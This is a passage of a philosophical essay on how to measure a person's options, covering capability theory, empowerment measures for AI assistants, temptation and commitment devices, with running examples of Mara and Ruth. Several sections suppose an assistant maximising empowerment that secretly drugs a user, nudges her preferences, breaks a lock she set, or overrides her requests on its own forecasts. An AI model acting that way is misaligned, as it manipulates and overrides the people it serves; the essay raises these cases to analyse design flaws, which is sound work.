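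What people can achieve with the same means depends on *conversion factors*, which capability theorists usually sort into personal factors such as health, social factors such as customs, and environmental factors such as climate and buildings. Suppose Mara and her neighbour each have £30 for the evening, and a concert ticket costs £20. The neighbour can walk to the hall, but Mara needs a taxi that costs £15, so the concert is only in his capability set. Equal incomes do not give people equal opportunities if some have to spend more to do the same things. Sen made this kind of objection to Rawls's primary goods.

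Conversion factors are facts about people and places, so taking them into account favours none of the theories. Choosing which capabilities to measure is more controversial, because somebody has decided to include singing and leave out lying in the bath. This is true even if an assistant cares only whether Mara *could* sing, which seems to respect her choices because it gives the assistant no reason to push her into the choir.

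In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), Ian Carter argues that the approach remains somewhat paternalist as long as it values capabilities only for the particular functionings they lead to. He thinks it could avoid paternalism completely by also recognizing the non-specific value of freedom. Rutger Claassen's *Capability Paternalism* (2014) examines cases where a government that wants to promote capabilities ends up promoting functionings instead. Martha Nussbaum, for example, would require children to go to school because they will need what they learn there as adults. Claassen warns that such exceptions could spread. Mara might be another exception, because her voice and her ease with strangers could fade if she stayed in every night. An assistant that wanted to preserve her capability for singing would then have a reason to make her sing.

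Avoiding paternalism would not make the approach neutral about well-being. A hedonist can object to a list of capabilities, as to any other list of goods, even if nobody makes Mara use those capabilities. Carter's remedy removes the need for a list, but it brings back the problem of measuring how much freedom a person has without judging what that freedom is for.

### Options a person doesn't know about

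The mobility benefit meets the means standard, because the benefits office would pay Mara if she filled in the form. She could afford the concert with the benefit, but she gains nothing from it while she doesn't know it exists.

In *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (2007), Garnett argues that we can make sense of an amount of liberty only if we count a person's ignorance and physical incompetence as obstacles to it. A combination safe shows why ignorance is a problem for a purely physical measure of liberty. Anyone with working fingers is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers and open the safe, but only someone who knows the combination can open it when she chooses.

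A person can also know that an option exists without knowing enough to judge it. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, propose several ways to rank sets that contain such options. One rule counts only the options the person knows well. Another counts those and subtracts the number of poorly known options, because unfamiliar options can make choosing harder. Suppose Mara sang in a choir at school but has seen only two of the six television channels. With P, she knows three of her options well and four poorly. With Q, leaving out the pottery class, she knows both of her options well. The first rule ranks P above Q, by 3 to 2, but the second ranks Q above P, by 2 to −1.

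Both rules reward an assistant for giving people information, which usually makes sense on every theory of well-being. If the assistant tells Mara about the benefit and she goes to the concert, she may enjoy it, get what she wanted and hear something beautiful. It is less clear how much she has to know before the benefit counts as within her reach. If it is described on page 40 of a council website that she could read but never will, whether she can reach it depends partly on her psychology.

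### The dilemma over psychology

Ruth knows about the train and has the ticket. To decide whether she can reach her sister, we have to decide whether she could bring herself to go.

If a person's options were only what she is disposed to do, they would depend on what she wants, and someone whose mind was completely made up would have only one. Ruth hasn't left her house for two years, so the journey would not be an option for her. But it would also not be an option for a fearless woman who stayed at home because she disliked her sister.

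We might instead ask what Ruth could do under better conditions. She might manage the journey after a course of therapy, or with a friend beside her. But most people could do many things under some conditions. A committed vegetarian could eat steak if he stopped caring about animals. So we have to decide which changes are improvements, and theories of well-being disagree about that. If Ruth is content at home and doesn't want treatment, a hedonist and a theorist of actual desires may both see nothing to improve. An objective-list theorist who thinks Ruth is missing out on friendship might disagree.

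Including psychology also affects which kinds of option an assistant will prefer. Watching television and opening a betting site take no courage. If Mara is too shy to sing in front of strangers, Q may leave her with only her book, while her shyness removes no options from P or R.

### What would happen if she tried

The best reply to the dilemma is that ability depends on what would happen if the person, as she is, tried. In Schmidt's refinement of David Hume's version of this idea, a person is able to do something if she would probably succeed if she tried, where trying means taking actual steps and not just forming a vague plan.

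This *conditional analysis* works well for most of Mara's evenings. The television channels count as reachable because she would succeed in watching them if she tried, even if she has no wish to. The pottery class doesn't count, since she would fail to get there. The woman who dislikes her sister would reach her if she set off, so that visit counts too. None of these answers depends on what anyone wants or on a theory of well-being.

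Ruth's case is harder, and the answer depends on how her agoraphobia works. Suppose she sometimes sets off, but panics and turns back nine times out of ten. She would probably fail, so the analysis implies that she is unable to go. Suppose instead that her fear is so strong that she never reaches for the door, though she would be fine once she was on the train. She would then succeed if she tried, so the analysis implies that she is able to go. This means that a more paralysing fear would give her more options, which would be strange.

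Schmidt considers a similar problem, in which a machine implanted in a person's brain stops her from forming a certain intention. She would succeed if she could form the intention and act on it, but she can't. Schmidt therefore adds that to be able to do something, a person must also be *able to attempt* it. This gives the right answer about the implant, but he admits that the analysis no longer explains ability in other terms. He can accept this because he only needs a good enough idea of when people are able to do things. Ruth's assistant needs more, because the question in her case was whether she is able to try.

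Trying is not all or nothing either. Ruth would probably run into the street if her house were on fire, so perhaps we should say that she *can* visit her sister, but only by enduring three hours of panic. The theories would then agree that she has this option but disagree about how good it is. A hedonist would subtract the panic from the pleasure of the visit, a desire theorist would ask how much Ruth wants to go despite the panic, and an objective-list theorist might regard the journey as an achievement. But this description is a problem for simply counting options, because curing Ruth's fear would replace a panicked visit with a calm one and leave the number of options the same.

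### The person inside the model

Designers of AI assistants have to answer these questions before measuring anyone's reach. ESR, which estimates empowerment from data, relies on what people are disposed to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* explains that this makes estimation simpler, because the available data come from how people behave now, not from more powerful ways they could behave. Ruth's data would contain no journeys, so her ticket would not increase her measured influence, and a new lift at the pottery studio would not increase Mara's until her behaviour changed.

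Economists who want to measure capability sets need to know about options that people don't take. Silva-Leander wrote in 2011 that nobody had managed to measure such a set, more than thirty years after Sen proposed the idea. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, records what people have achieved. Researchers can't observe unchosen options, so they have to infer them from a model of behavior. Silva-Leander thinks this conflicts with Sen's own view that people do not follow the predictable patterns economists assume. For example, we could not predict a religious fast from someone's food supplies. He would instead study how people make decisions and whether they intentionally achieve valuable things, and he welcomes the moral judgments this involves.

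Heitzig and Potham use a model of behaviour to measure how well a person could attain each possible goal. Their measure is also a conditional analysis, but its condition is that she has the goal, not that she tries to reach it. This is an advantage in Ruth's case, because if the model predicts that she would stay indoors however much she wanted to see her sister, the visit adds almost nothing to her power.

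The answer is only as good as the model, though. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a person by these parameters:

- how often she acts out of habit
- what her habits are
- how reliably she otherwise chooses actions that serve her goal, which they call her rationality
- how she expects other people to behave

Their 2026 paper uses a more general form, which assumes a rule specifying how people would act in every situation for every possible goal.

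In the 2025 model, people are also assumed to expect the worst of the robot unless it has committed itself to something better. Heitzig and Potham explain that they include this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons, and "not for realism". That may be good engineering, but it means the measured reach of a person who trusts the robot may differ from her real reach.

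Rationality can change the ranking of option sets. Suppose Mara is $w$ times as likely to choose the evening that serves her goal as any particular other evening. If she has $k$ options, she reaches her goal with probability

$$\frac{w}{w+k-1},$$

so a longer menu leads to more mistakes. The next table uses the exponent that Heitzig and Potham recommend, ignores delay and leaves out the pottery class. It gives Mara's power in bits.

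| Reliability $w$ | P (7 options) | Q (2 options) | R (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.86 | 1.80 |

Each set ranks first at one level of reliability. The best number of options is generally about $w-1$, so the robot will avoid overwhelming people with choices. This improves on a plain count. Still, R ranks first in the middle row only because five happens to be the right number of options for Mara, and four of those five would cost her her savings.

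Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could estimate a person's rationality from observations, and they cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Mistakes in this estimate could be serious. An assistant that estimated Mara's reliability at 20 when it was really 4 would choose P to give her 2.05 bits, but she would get only 0.16. Heitzig and Potham say their warning about wishful thinking applies particularly to the model of human behaviour.

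### Enlarging reach by changing the person

The table also shows that the assistant could do more for Mara's score by changing Mara than by changing her evenings. If her reliability is 4, none of P, Q and R gives her more than 0.36 bits. Once she has P, raising her reliability to 20 adds 1.89 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that if a person's rationality varies with her situation, their robot has a reason to choose situations in which she is more rational. They expect the robot to provide useful information and teach people skills. Mara's assistant might also let her rest before asking her to choose, but her score would rise just as much if it secretly gave her a stimulant with the same effect.

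Habits create a similar incentive. Suppose Mara can read or sing, but out of habit she reads on nine evenings out of ten, even when her goal is to sing. She would have only $\log_2(1^2 + 0.1^2) \approx 0.01$ bits of power, and breaking the habit would give her a full bit. If the habit frustrates her, a desire theorist may favor breaking it. A hedonist has no reason to favor breaking it if Mara enjoys her book as much as she would enjoy singing.

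An assistant that maximized effective empowerment might also interfere with Mara's preferences. If she reads on nine evenings out of ten simply because she prefers to, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. Persuading her to alternate between reading and singing would raise it to 1 bit, but she would get what she prefers less often.

If effective reach excludes whatever a person could not bring herself to do, scruples reduce it just as phobias do. A man who couldn't cheat a friend has fewer options than a man who could. An assistant that treated Ruth's fear as an obstacle to remove would need some way to tell that this man's loyalty isn't an obstacle too. It could ask whether the trait makes him miserable, whether he wants to be rid of it, or whether it is a virtue, but each of these tests fits most naturally with a different theory of well-being.

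A designer might avoid the problem by calculating reach with the habits, fears and reliability the person has today. The assistant would then gain nothing by drugging Mara or weakening anyone's scruples. It would also get no credit for teaching Mara to read music, or for treating Ruth's agoraphobia, even if she begged for help. Worse, it would record no loss if its constant assistance made Mara forgetful and dependent.

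A rule that the assistant may change people only with their consent seems better. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all accept limits on what others may do to a person without agreeing that consent makes her life go better. The rule could therefore be neutral about well-being, but it requires other assumptions. The designer has to distinguish changing Mara from changing her surroundings, even though a change in surroundings, such as joining a choir, might change her a good deal. The designer also has to decide whether Ruth's present or later view counts if she refuses treatment now but would be grateful afterwards.

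Even with a consent rule, the measure would count a successful cure as a gain in Ruth's power. An assistant that maximized this measure would therefore have a reason to persuade her to agree, and the designer would have to decide how often it could ask and what it could say.

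## Preference for flexibility and preference for commitment

A person's consent can depend on when the assistant asks for it. On Monday morning Mara might ask it to keep betting sites off her phone, and at eleven that night she might ask it for one. Economists analyse such cases with a theory of *menu choice*, in which a person first chooses a set of options and later chooses one option from it. Mara might pick a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime, for example. Her choice of restaurant can show whether she wants to keep her options open or remove some.

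### Uncertain tastes

The classic account of why people keep options open comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Let $A \succsim B$ now mean that a person likes having set $A$ at least as much as having set $B$. Kreps's axioms are:

- *Ordering:* she can compare any two sets, and her ranking is transitive.
- *Monotonicity:* if $A$ contains $B$, then $A \succsim B$.
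- *Redundancy:* if adding $B$ to $A$ makes no difference to her, it still makes no difference after $A$ has gained other options. In symbols, if $A \sim A \cup B$, then $A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C$ for every $C$.

Kreps proved that, if the number of options is finite, a person satisfies these axioms if and only if she acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes. There is then a list of possible tastes $s$, each with a utility function $u_s$, such that she ranks sets by

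$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

which is the expected-maximum formula with the probabilities absorbed into the utilities.

Suppose Mara will want either company or quiet this evening. If she wants company, the choir is worth 3 to her and reading 1. If she wants quiet, the choir is worth 0 and reading 2. Across the two cases, the choir alone scores $3 + 0 = 3$ and reading alone $1 + 2 = 3$, but having both options scores $3 + 2 = 5$, because she can choose the better one in each case. Someone sure of her tastes would never value having both options above having only the better one.

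The theorem takes monotonicity as an axiom, so it can't be evidence for it. Kreps describes people who never mind an added option, but does not show that everyone is like this or that such people are better off with more options. If Mara would rather not have the betting sites, she violates the axiom and the theorem does not apply to her.

The theorem's "as if" claim is also weak. One way to prove the theorem is to find, for each set, every option that would add nothing to it, and then invent a taste that only the remaining options satisfy. With suitable weights, these invented tastes reproduce the whole ranking, even if the person has never had any of them. The cardinality ranking satisfies all three axioms, so a person who merely counted her options would also act as if she were unsure of her tastes.

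### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian dish in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. They replace monotonicity with an axiom called *Set Betweenness*: if $A \succsim B$, then $A \succsim A \cup B \succsim B$. So combining two menus gives her something no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. Together with three standard axioms about ordering, continuity and lotteries, this implies that she values a menu at

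$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here $u(x)$ is how good $x$ is for her if it is the only option on the menu, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. She chooses the option with the highest $u + v$. If another option is more tempting, resisting it makes her worse off by the difference in $v$.

Let a salad have $u = 4$ and $v = 0$, and a burger $u = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| Menu | Highest $u+v$ | Highest $v$ | Value | What she eats |
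|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 | Salad |
| Salad and burger | 4 | 2 | 2 | Salad |
| Burger | 3 | 2 | 1 | Burger |

Removing the burger from the longer menu raises the menu's value from 2 to 4, although she would have eaten the salad anyway, and the gain comes entirely from not having to resist. If the burger's $v$ were 4 instead of 2, she would give in, and the longer menu would be worth $5 - 4 = 1$, the same as the burger alone. The dominance argument for adding options fails in both cases, because the extra option makes her worse off even when she resists it, and when she gives in, she doesn't choose what is best by her own morning ranking.

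Monotonicity and Set Betweenness are hard to combine. If $A \succsim B$, monotonicity implies $A \cup B \succsim A$ and Set Betweenness implies $A \succsim A \cup B$, so $A \cup B$ ties with $A$. A person who satisfied both would therefore rank sets by their best member and would never pay to add or remove an inferior option, though real people sometimes do both. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall 2013) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's model to a person who expects temptation and is unsure what would be best for her.

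An older model by Robert Strotz treats the woman in the morning and the woman at lunchtime as two selves with different preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing an option can never be a clear improvement in that model, because one self gains and the other loses. In their own model, the woman is one person with unchanging preferences, and she is unambiguously better off without the temptation. But this conclusion treats her ranking of menus as the measure of her well-being, which suits a desire theorist better than a hedonist. A hedonist would count any unpleasantness in resisting the burger, but also the pleasure of eating it, and might conclude that she should eat it. An objective-list theorist who counts virtue among the goods, as Fletcher does, might think that resisting the burger is good for her, in which case removing it would take away a chance to exercise self-control.

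People can prefer a shorter menu for reasons other than temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites work on regret, in which people avoid having an option because they would later be sorry not to have chosen it. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, consider options that a person cannot compare. Their example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner in Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live. She would rather have had no choice, whichever child survived, so she ranks each single option above the pair. This ranking violates both Set Betweenness and monotonicity.

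### Who wants commitment, and who benefits

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) report an early field experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients a savings account that allowed no withdrawals, except in emergencies, until the client reached a date or an amount she had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so clients received no financial reward for giving up access to their money. Even so, 202 (28%) opened the restricted account, and 167 of these also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group, a difference of about 411 pesos ($8).

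The study shows that some people will give up options without payment and that doing so changes their behaviour, but not that they understood what they were choosing. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of an American gym. Each participant could take $80 for certain, or $80 only if she visited the gym at least 8 times in the next four weeks. The researchers repeated the offer with thresholds of 12 and 16 visits. A person with no self-control problem has no reason to take the conditional payment, but 64% of participants took it at 8 visits, 49% at 12 and 32% at 16.

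Carrera and colleagues then offered $80 on the condition that participants visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of the people who had committed to going more also committed to going less. Nobody who wants to control her exercise has a reason to take both contracts, so much of the demand seems to have come from mistakes in valuing the offers. Telling people about their past attendance, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits, reduced demand for the contracts to go more. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who took these contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. The estimate uses a "long-run criterion", meaning that they valued visits by people's plans rather than by how people feel when it is time to go, so people often chose badly even by the standard of their own plans. Carrera and colleagues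 note that commitment might work better in other settings.

People can make the opposite mistake too. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. The usual loan there lets borrowers repay whenever they like within three months, but if they fail to repay in full, they lose their collateral and everything they have paid. The experiment assigned some borrowers to this flexible contract and others to three monthly instalments with a 2% fee for late instalments, and let a third group choose between the two.

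A borrower with the flexible contract could have paid the same instalments on the same dates without risking a fee, so the structured contract only took options away. Yet it cut borrowers' average financial costs by 19% and their probability of default by 17.5%. Only 11% of those who had a choice chose it, and the borrowers who would have turned it down saved money as well. Impatience could explain their refusal only if their discount rates were above 1,000%. DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfidence is more likely. On average, borrowers gave themselves a 92% chance of recovering their collateral, but 44% of the ordinary loans ended in default.

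DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their borrowers with American payday borrowers, who wanted commitment but gained little from it in a 2022 study by Hunt Allcott and others. People who commit themselves can also choose the wrong terms. In the *When Commitment Fails* experiment, low-income savers designed their own savings plans and penalties, and 55% broke their plans and lost money. One possible explanation is that their penalties were too weak.

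Temptation may also matter less in some parts of life than people assume. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) asked why people say they value privacy but give away personal data for very little. If they are giving in to temptation, they should want to commit in advance, but if they are unsure of the risks, they should want to be able to change their minds. In an online experiment that put prices on commitment and flexibility, participants' choices favoured flexibility.

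These studies measured savings, visits, debts and choices, not how well people's lives went. They still show that a helper can't tell who would benefit from a smaller option set just by seeing who asks for one.

### Schubert and Sugden on self-constraint

Robert Sugden's case for opportunity would not depend on such evidence, because his *opportunity criterion* does not assume that people choose well. Under this criterion, a person has an interest in being able to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on at the moment of choice. Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that Sugden's account assumes that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any kind of self-constraint. He thinks Sugden's ideal of a "responsible person" lacks psychological substance and is not a convincing role model.

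In a reply with the same title, Sugden summarizes why Schubert thinks people commonly want constraints. Constraints can help people keep a coherent view of themselves, spare them too many choices, and protect them from strong passing emotions. Schubert would therefore ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences, instead of whether they let people satisfy the preferences they happen to have.

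Sugden answers that a responsible person regards her future preferences as her own, even if they aren't the ones she would now like to have. She can do this without approving of every whim in advance. When she leaves a decision open, she delegates it to herself at a later time, and by then she may have thought carefully about what to do or cultivated better tastes.

He also thinks Schubert exaggerates how often people want constraints. Later research did not replicate a well-known experiment in which shoppers bought less jam after seeing 24 varieties than after seeing six, and shops with enormous ranges do very well. He argues against Schubert's alternative by comparing a supermarket that sells everything you normally buy with a small shop that sells only things you have never tried. You might develop more new preferences at the small shop, but most people would do their weekly shopping at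 the supermarket.

Sugden concedes that some people want outside help to resist harmful and addictive products, that wanting such help need not be irresponsible in the ordinary sense, and that his criterion may need amending for such cases. He maintains that these cases are exceptional, but the evidence is mixed, since 11% of the pawnshop borrowers, 28% of the Philippine savers and up to 64% of the gym members chose a constraint, some of them by mistake.

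Sugden's view may be reasonable for public policy, but it does not support the claim that larger option sets serve people better on every theory of well-being. He bases his criterion on consumer sovereignty, and says the core of this idea "is not a judgement about well-being". Most of the pawnshop borrowers wanted the flexible contract, so his criterion supports letting them have it, but this doesn't make losing their jewellery good for them.

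### When the planner and the later chooser disagree

Suppose that in the morning Mara wants her evening set to be {reading}, but at eleven o'clock she wants it to include the four betting sites. None of the three theories always favours the same preference.

A hedonist gives neither preference special authority. She would count Mara's pleasure and suffering equally whenever they occurred, including any frustration at being unable to bet. The total probably favours the morning plan. But if Fletcher's ascetic had locked away every pleasure that might later tempt him, a hedonist would hope that he could still get at them.

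Desire theorists again disagree about which desires count. Counting only what Parfit calls global desires favours the planner, but summing all of Mara's desires might favour the later chooser if her urge to bet were strong enough. Earlier desires don't automatically take priority, since few people think a contented accountant is worse off because she wanted to be a ballet dancer when she was six.

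An objective-list theorist would compare what the two choosers want to do. Betting offers little that appears on any such list, so the theorist would probably support the morning plan. But if Mara had planned to spend the evening on tax returns and a friend invited her to supper at the last minute, friendship would be a reason to side with the later chooser. A theorist who values autonomy might see self-binding as an exercise of autonomy, a loss of it, or both.

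None of this affects an option-counting objective. The planner wants a set $S$, and the later chooser wants $S$ with some further options. The second set contains the first, so a count ranks it higher whatever those options are. Any sum of positive weights gives the same ranking, as does channel capacity if each action reliably leads to a different outcome. In a dispute over removing an option, these measures always favour the person who wants to keep it, who in cases of self-binding is the later chooser. Even a measure that satisfies only monotonicity can never give the assistant a reason to grant the planner's request.

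Looking further ahead does not change this if the measure counts everything Mara *could* do. Suppose she has two evenings and could spend her savings on a concert on the second, but betting on the first evening would cost her all of them and leave her only her book. Without the betting sites, she has two possible plans: read on both evenings, or read and then go to the concert. With the sites, she has ten:

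- If she reads first, she can then read, go to the concert or use one of the four sites, which makes six plans.
- If she bets first, she can use any of the four sites and then read, which makes four more.

The count rises from two to ten because it includes every way of losing the money.

A measure based on predictions of what Mara *will* do may give a different result. Heitzig and Potham's robot would have a reason to withhold the sites if it expected Mara to lose her savings on them. But it would be acting on its forecast rather than her request, so it might withhold the sites even if she had never objected to them, or provide them even though she had begged it not to, if it expected no loss of power.

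### Binding oneself as one more option

A defender of counting can reply that the power to bind oneself is also an option. If the assistant offers Mara a lock for the betting sites, she can do something in the morning that she couldn't do before. A measure that counts options should therefore count the lock, and Mara can decide whether to use it.

The reply is right that offering a lock need not conflict with enlarging option sets. But whether the lock adds anything to the count depends on what counts as one option. If the assistant counts only what Mara might end up doing in the evening, she has five options with or without the lock, because reading is on the list already. Sugden's formal analysis has a similar result, since it gives opportunities to restrict one's later opportunities a value of zero. The lock adds an option only if "reading with the sites locked" differs from "reading with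 the sites open". An assistant that accepts this distinction has to compare different kinds of lock:

| What Mara has in the morning | Plans if she leaves the sites open | Plans if she locks them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 5 | – | 5 |
| A lock that she can't undo | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A lock that she can undo | 5 | 6 | 11 |

With a lock she can undo, she can lock the sites and either leave them locked or unlock them and choose among all five options. This lock gives a much higher count than the secure lock, although it protects her much less. The secure lock adds only one to the total for no lock, so the assistant would value it the same as a fifth betting site.

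Designers of software for limiting phone use must similarly decide how strict to make it. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes why this is difficult. Apple's Screen Time, for example, makes it easy for users to ignore the limits they set for themselves. Strict tools help users reach their goals but often frustrate them so much that they stop using the tools. A designer who wanted to help would look for a level of strictness that works without driving people away. The designer cannot find that level by counting the plans open to the user.

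If the assistant offered every kind of lock, it wouldn't have to choose between them, but it would still have to respect the one Mara picked. Once she has used the secure lock, her evening set contains only reading. If the assistant then recalculates, it can raise the count from one to five by breaking the lock. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them not to release him even if he begs. A sailor who wanted to maximize Odysseus's options would untie him before he begged. Markets have a milder version of the same problem. Sugden points out that they tend to supply both devices for self-constraint and ways to escape them. Self-constraint may therefore work only if the law forbids some voluntary sales.

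The designer could prevent this by having the assistant evaluate Mara's options once, in the morning, and then keep its promise. Mara would then be able to bind herself. But the designer would have given Mara's earlier choice authority over her later ones, and counting reachable outcomes doesn't justify that. The designer would also have to decide how far this authority extends, such as whether Mara can bind herself for ten years as well as for an evening, and whether the assistant should still refuse to open sites she locked last month if she regrets it after a week of careful thought.

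A waiting period is a sensible compromise. The assistant could unlock the sites 24 hours after Mara asked, so a passing urge would not get her access but a settled change of mind would. People who disagree about well-being might accept this as a fair procedure, just as they might accept a rule about consent. But whether 24 hours is better for Mara than an hour or a month depends on how much pleasure, satisfied desire or objective good she would gain or lose by waiting.

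For Mara's original evening, the assistant also has to decide whether to add the betting sites. Suppose reading has $u = 4$ and $v = 0$, and each betting site has $u = 0$ and $v = 3$. On Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, reading alone is worth 4 and R is worth $4 - 3 = 1$, even though Mara never places a bet. A single site would do as much harm as four, since only the most tempting option counts. The formula may understate the harm of the other three. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate, which would violate Set Betweenness, and *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that the axiom also excludes other plausible kinds of temptation. A plain count gives R five points and reading alone one.

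The assistant could leave the sites out for users who ask it to, and some would ask. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) found that about a quarter of players used voluntary limits when an online game offered them. But a user as confident as the pawnshop borrowers would see no need to ask, and she might lose her savings. To protect her too, the designer would have to leave the sites out for everyone who had not asked for them, or add a delay before anyone could use them. The designer would restrict betting sites in this way, but not choirs, only if she had already judged that betting is more likely than singing to be bad for people.
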